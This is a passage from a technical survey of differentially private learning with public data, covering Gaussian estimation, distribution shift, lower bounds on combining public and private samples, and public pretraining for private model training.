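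For mixtures, a reviewer of the paper suggested avoiding this problem by fixing the public samples and running the public-private learner repeatedly on meaningless private data. By the argument behind the packing bound, each run still outputs a distribution near the true one with probability at least about exp(−εn), so enough runs produce a suitable list. This takes finite time but requires on the order of exp(εn) runs. The VC method has no such remedy in general, because it must enumerate every way the sets can divide the samples, and for some collections no algorithm can do that.

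### What changes under approximate DP

The equivalence with compression applies to pure DP. Ben-David and colleagues asked how much public data a class needs under approximate DP, where Gaussians are learnable without any. At a 2022 workshop, Ashtiani had conjectured that every class learnable without privacy is also learnable under approximate DP.

In *Not All Learnable Distribution Classes are Privately Learnable*, Bun, Kamath and colleagues (2024) found a partial counterexample. Each distribution in their class describes d biased coins, where d can be any whole number from 2 up. With probability α/2, a sample shows a toss of all d coins, and otherwise it shows a toss of one coin chosen at random. Without privacy, about 1/α³ samples are enough to reach error α, whatever d is, because the rare samples show every coin at once. Under approximate DP with a suitably small δ, the number of samples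 needed grows at least as fast as √d, up to logarithmic factors. Since d has no limit, no finite number of samples is enough for the whole class.

The counterexample works only at a fixed error. Achieving an error well below α/2 would require learning the joint distribution of all d coins, which takes more samples as d grows, with or without privacy. The usual definition of learnability requires every positive error to be achievable, so under that definition the class is not learnable even without privacy.

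Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues, including Kamath, Bie and Singhal, proved the conjecture under the usual definition in *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* (2026). Two of the co-authors independently obtained the first proof, which was for countable domains, by prompting GPT-5.6 Sol.

The algorithm splits the private data into about log(1/δ)/ε blocks and runs a non-private learner on each. It then draws a synthetic dataset from each block's estimate, using the same random numbers for all of them. This is like scattering random points over a graph and assigning each block the first point that falls under its own density curve. If the curves are nearly identical, the blocks almost always get the same point. Most blocks therefore produce exactly the same synthetic dataset, and the algorithm releases it if it is the most common by a clear margin. One person's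 record affects only one block, so it can change only one of the synthetic datasets. A non-private learner can then use the released dataset without further privacy loss.

Under approximate DP, every learnable class of distributions can be learned without public data. Public data may still reduce the number of private samples needed, because the general method requires many. For Gaussians, its sample bound grows roughly as d⁶/α⁴, which is about 10 billion for d = 10 and α = 0.1, ignoring constants. Specialised algorithms need far fewer. The method does not extend to classification, because a classifier predicts labels without describing how the examples are distributed, so it cannot generate a synthetic dataset.

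## When public and private data differ, and when public data does not help

The accuracy results so far assume that public and private records come from the same distribution. But the public records may come from another hospital or an older survey, and people who opt out of privacy may differ from people who do not. This mismatch, called distribution shift, does not affect the privacy guarantee, but it could make the estimate very inaccurate. Bie and colleagues proved that Gaussian estimation still works under even an extreme mismatch, as long as the public data is Gaussian too.

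### Public data from another Gaussian

Suppose the d + 1 public samples come from a Gaussian whose total variation distance from the private one is at most γ, where γ can be any number below 1. Under pure DP, the algorithm then needs about

n ≈ d²/α² + d² log(d/(αβ(1 − γ)))/(αε)

private samples. The only change from the case without shift is the factor 1 − γ inside the logarithm. At γ = 0.9 it adds 2.3 to the logarithm. Under concentrated DP the shift affects only terms of order d/α and d^1.5, so it matters even less in high dimensions.

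The cost is low because two Gaussians that overlap at all cannot have wildly different parameters. In one dimension, the proof measures overlap by the integral of √(pq), where p and q are the two densities. This integral is at least 1 − γ when the total variation distance is at most γ. For Gaussians it equals

√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

Neither factor exceeds 1, so each must be at least 1 − γ. The exponential factor limits the gap between the means to √(8 ln(1/(1 − γ))) times the larger standard deviation, and the square-root factor limits the ratio of the standard deviations to 2/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, the means differ by at most about 4.3 times the larger standard deviation, and the standard deviations by a factor of at most 200.

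These bounds are loose. At distance 0.9, two bell curves of equal width have means 3.3 standard deviations apart, and two with the same mean differ in width by a factor of about 23. This matters little because the private sample complexity grows only with the logarithm of the bounds.

In d dimensions the same argument applies along every direction, since projecting two distributions onto a line cannot increase the total variation distance between them. The public samples may now overstate or understate the private spread, so after preconditioning the bound K on the covariance grows by a factor of 16/(1 − γ)⁸, which is 1.6 billion at γ = 0.9. In the earlier example with d = 50, K was already 1.4 billion, so the natural logarithm of K doubles from 21 to 42.

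The algorithm uses γ to set its range parameters, so the analyst still has to supply one bound in advance, though it can be very cautious. Bie and colleagues give the example γ = 1 − 1/d^100, which for d = 50 allows the means to be up to 56 standard deviations apart and adds about 390 to the logarithm. Total variation distance becomes an awkward measure for much larger shifts. A gap of 1,000 standard deviations makes log(1/(1 − γ)) about 125,000, whereas bounding the gap directly would contribute only log(1,000), or about 7.

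The theorem depends heavily on both distributions being Gaussian. Suppose the private data follows a bell curve centred at 0 with standard deviation 1. Each public sample comes from that same curve with probability 0.1 and from a copy of it centred at 1,000,000 with probability 0.9. The distance between the two distributions is again 0.9, but the algorithm uses two public samples in one dimension, and there is an 81% chance that both come from the distant curve. The algorithm would then look for the private data a million standard deviations from where it is.

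### Data that is only roughly Gaussian

Ben-David and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption for both datasets but limited the shift more tightly. Their learner accepts any public and private distributions within a distance of 1/3 of each other. With probability at least 9/10, it outputs a distribution within 3 · OPT + α of the private one, where OPT is the distance from the private distribution to the nearest Gaussian. This guarantee is agnostic, meaning that the private distribution need not be Gaussian. The learner satisfies pure DP and needs a constant multiple of d public samples and about as many private samples as in the exact Gaussian case.

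The method relies on robust compression, in which the samples come from a distribution that is only close to the one the receiver must reconstruct. The sender therefore passes on only samples that fit the target distribution. The learner has no sender to choose samples, so it tries combinations of public samples, and some of these combinations contain only suitable samples.

The limit is 1/3 because the compression scheme for Gaussians works when the distance between the source of the samples and the target is at most 2/3. If OPT is at most 1/3, the public distribution is within 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of the nearest Gaussian, so the scheme works. If OPT is larger, then 3 · OPT exceeds 1 and any output meets the guarantee. Private selection among candidates usually introduces this factor of 3.

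If 2% of patients have readings that no bell curve fits and the rest follow a Gaussian, OPT is at most 0.02 and the error is at most 0.06 + α. At OPT = 0.2, the bound is above 0.6, which is of little use. The learner also takes exponential time because it uses the compression approach. If an analyst trusts the Gaussian model, the 2022 theorem gives a fast algorithm that tolerates almost any shift. Otherwise, the 2023 result applies, provided that the public and private distributions share at least two thirds of their probability.

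### Limits on combining the two sources

Ullah, Menart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* whether public data can also make an estimate more accurate when the analyst already has the necessary bounds. They studied stochastic convex optimization, which means choosing parameters w to minimize an expected loss that is convex in w, as in linear and logistic regression. The analyst knows that w has length at most D and that the loss changes by at most G per unit change in w. Public and private records come from the same distribution, and the algorithm satisfies approximate DP.

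An analyst with m public and n private records has two simple options. One is to discard the private records and use an ordinary algorithm. The other is to treat all N = n + m records as private. The better of the two has an excess loss of about

GD · min{1/√m, 1/√N + √d/(Nε)},

ignoring a factor of √log(1/δ) in the last term. Ullah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can beat this by more than a constant factor on every distribution, apart from that logarithmic factor in some cases. Suppose a model has a million parameters, there are 100,000 records in all, and GD = ε = 1. Treating everything as private gives an excess loss of about 0.013. The public records alone would match that if there were about 5,800 of them. With 1,000 public records, the analyst might as well protect them too.

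Under pure DP, the lower bound becomes GD/√m when d exceeds a constant multiple of Nε. Adding the private records then improves the error by at most a constant factor over using the public records alone.

Public data without labels is more useful. Ullah and colleagues studied models that predict from a weighted sum of features, using labeled private examples and unlabeled public ones. Their algorithm projects the private features onto the space that the public features span, then trains privately in that smaller space. With about nε public examples, the excess loss is on the order of 1/√n + 1/√(nε), regardless of the number of features. For n = 10,000, ε = 1 and a million features, the excess loss is about 0.11 without public data and about 0.02 with it, ignoring constants and logarithms.

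This does not contradict the bound for labeled data. If those 10,000 public examples had labels, the analyst could train on them alone and do at least as well. Unlabeled examples cannot solve the problem by themselves, but they help because they show which directions matter. Even complete knowledge of the feature distribution would not improve the rate further.

Setlur, Thaker and Ullman (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Public-Private Learning under Distribution Shift*, extended the negative results to data from different sources. They considered Gaussians with identity covariance whose public and private means are up to τ apart. The goal is to estimate the private mean to within α under approximate DP. A shift might seem to leave room for a useful combination, with plentiful public data giving a rough answer and scarce private data correcting it. Setlur and colleagues ruled this out, up to constant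 factors:

- If τ is small compared with α, the analyst needs either d/α² public samples or d/(αε) + d/α² samples in total.
- If τ is large compared with α, the analyst needs d/(αε) + d/α² private samples, however many public ones there are.

For d = 100, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this requires either about 400 public samples or about 2,400 samples in total when the shift is small. When the shift is large, all 2,400 must be private.

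The proof without shift measures how strongly the estimate M(X) correlates with each record Xᵢ, using the quantity

Zᵢ = ⟨Xᵢ − μ, M(X) − μ⟩.

An accurate estimate has to draw on the data, which forces the sum of all the Zᵢ to be at least of order d on average. Privacy keeps the average contribution of each private record to about εα. The public records have no such limit, but the spread of the data keeps their total contribution to about α√(md). Therefore

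d ≲ nεα + α√(md),

and at least one term on the right must be of order d. That requires either n ≳ d/(αε) or m ≳ d/α². To handle shift, Setlur and colleagues draw the difference between the means at random from all directions and give the public records less weight as τ grows. Public data can then pin down the public mean exactly without revealing which way the private mean lies from it.

They proved the same thresholds for linear regression, where the public and private coefficients may differ by τ. The features are known to have identity covariance, so public data isn't needed to rescale them. Cao and colleagues' regression method helped because the spread of the features was unknown.

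### Why the positive and negative results agree

Kamath and his co-authors used public data to remove the need for range parameters under pure and concentrated DP. The lower bounds concern the error that remains when the range is already known or not needed. Ullah and colleagues assume that the data and parameters lie in regions of known size, even for pure DP, and describe Kamath's 2022 paper as addressing the case of unknown range. Setlur and colleagues work under approximate DP, which can learn Gaussians without range parameters. Their difficult cases also place the private mean at a moderate distance from the origin, so a public sample adds little information about its location.

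Setlur and colleagues' lower bound for approximate DP also applies to stricter versions of DP, and therefore to Kamath's algorithms. It shows that they leave little room for improvement. When the covariance is known, the candidate-list method already matches the form of the bound, d/α² + d/(αε), with one public sample. Up to constants and logarithms, each further public sample can replace at most one private record, until there are enough public samples to do without the private data.

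The large-shift result is consistent with this. Under pure DP with no prior bounds, a few public samples from a distant Gaussian make an otherwise impossible problem solvable, but they don't reduce the number of private samples below what an analyst with good bounds would need.

### Public data for training models

Machine-learning models have far more parameters than the Gaussians in these theorems, and their public data usually differs much more from the private data. Private training typically computes a gradient for each record, which is the direction that record would move the parameters. It then clips the gradients to limit their length and adds noise. The noise affects every parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

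Some methods reduce the noise by projecting private gradients onto the few directions in which public gradients vary most. In 2023, Xin Gu, Kamath and Zhiwei Steven Wu proposed a way to choose the public dataset for such methods. Their gradient subspace distance compares the k main directions of the public gradients with those of the private gradients. If the angles between the two subspaces are θ₁, …, θ_k, the distance is √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k), which is 0 when the subspaces coincide and √k when they are perpendicular. They proved that the excess loss scales with this distance, and in their experiments models were more accurate when the distance was smaller. Total variation distance would be useless for this choice because it is close to 1 for almost any two image datasets.

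A more common approach is to pretrain a model on web data and then adapt it to the private records. Florian Tramèr, Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned this practice in a 2022 paper on large-scale public pretraining. People's personal information can appear on the web without their consent, so a model trained on it may expose that information even if the later training is differentially private. Calling such a model "private" could mislead the public. They also doubted that the standard tests show how well the approach works on sensitive data such as medical scans, which may have no close public equivalent. In contrast, every class in CIFAR-10, a popular stand-in for private data, also appears in ImageNet, a popular public dataset.

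Thaker, Setlur and colleagues, in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, tested that last doubt on three image datasets. PCam contains tissue images that may show tumours, while fMoW and RESISC45 contain satellite and aerial images. The public model was CLIP, pretrained on about two billion web images paired with text. They compared its accuracy with no further training ("zero-shot") to that of training from scratch, finetuning the whole network, and linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a final linear layer. Without privacy, the accuracies were as follows.

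| | PCam (2 classes) | fMoW (62 classes) | RESISC45 (45 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Zero-shot | 51.2% | 1.64% | 56.3% |
| Trained from scratch | 78.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Finetuned | 82.5% | 58.2% | 93.6% |
| Linear probing | 83.5% | 42.1% | 91.7% |

They then repeated the training under approximate DP, with ε between 0.3 and 5. Pretrained features improved accuracy by up to 67% over private training from scratch, which reached only about 10% on fMoW and RESISC45 at small ε. Linear probing beat finetuning on all three datasets, although finetuning had been clearly better on fMoW without privacy. This is likely because linear probing adds noise to far fewer parameters. For RESISC45, the final layer has about 23,000 weights, compared with tens of millions in the whole network. Features from a smaller public dataset of 14 million images gave lower accuracy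 but still beat training from scratch.

The evidence that public pretraining helps is weakest for medical data, where the concern is greatest. On PCam, the only medical dataset, pretraining improved private accuracy by at most 4%. RESISC45 also differs less from the pretraining data than it appears to, since CLIP scored 56.3% on it before seeing any of the private data. Satellite and aerial images make up only 0.03% of the two billion pretraining images, but that is still 600,000. The experiments don't address the objection about people's consent.

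To explain the gains, Thaker and colleagues analysed a linear model in which the private task's coefficients can differ entirely from those of the public tasks, but all the coefficients lie in the same k-dimensional subspace. The learner can estimate this subspace from public data and then run private regression inside it, which takes about as many private samples as a k-dimensional problem instead of a d-dimensional one. If k = 20 and d = 500, the number of private samples falls by a factor of about 25. Setlur and colleagues' lower bound lacks this structure because it lets the shift point in any of the d directions. However, if the learner searches only within the estimated subspace, no amount of private data can correct an error in that estimate.
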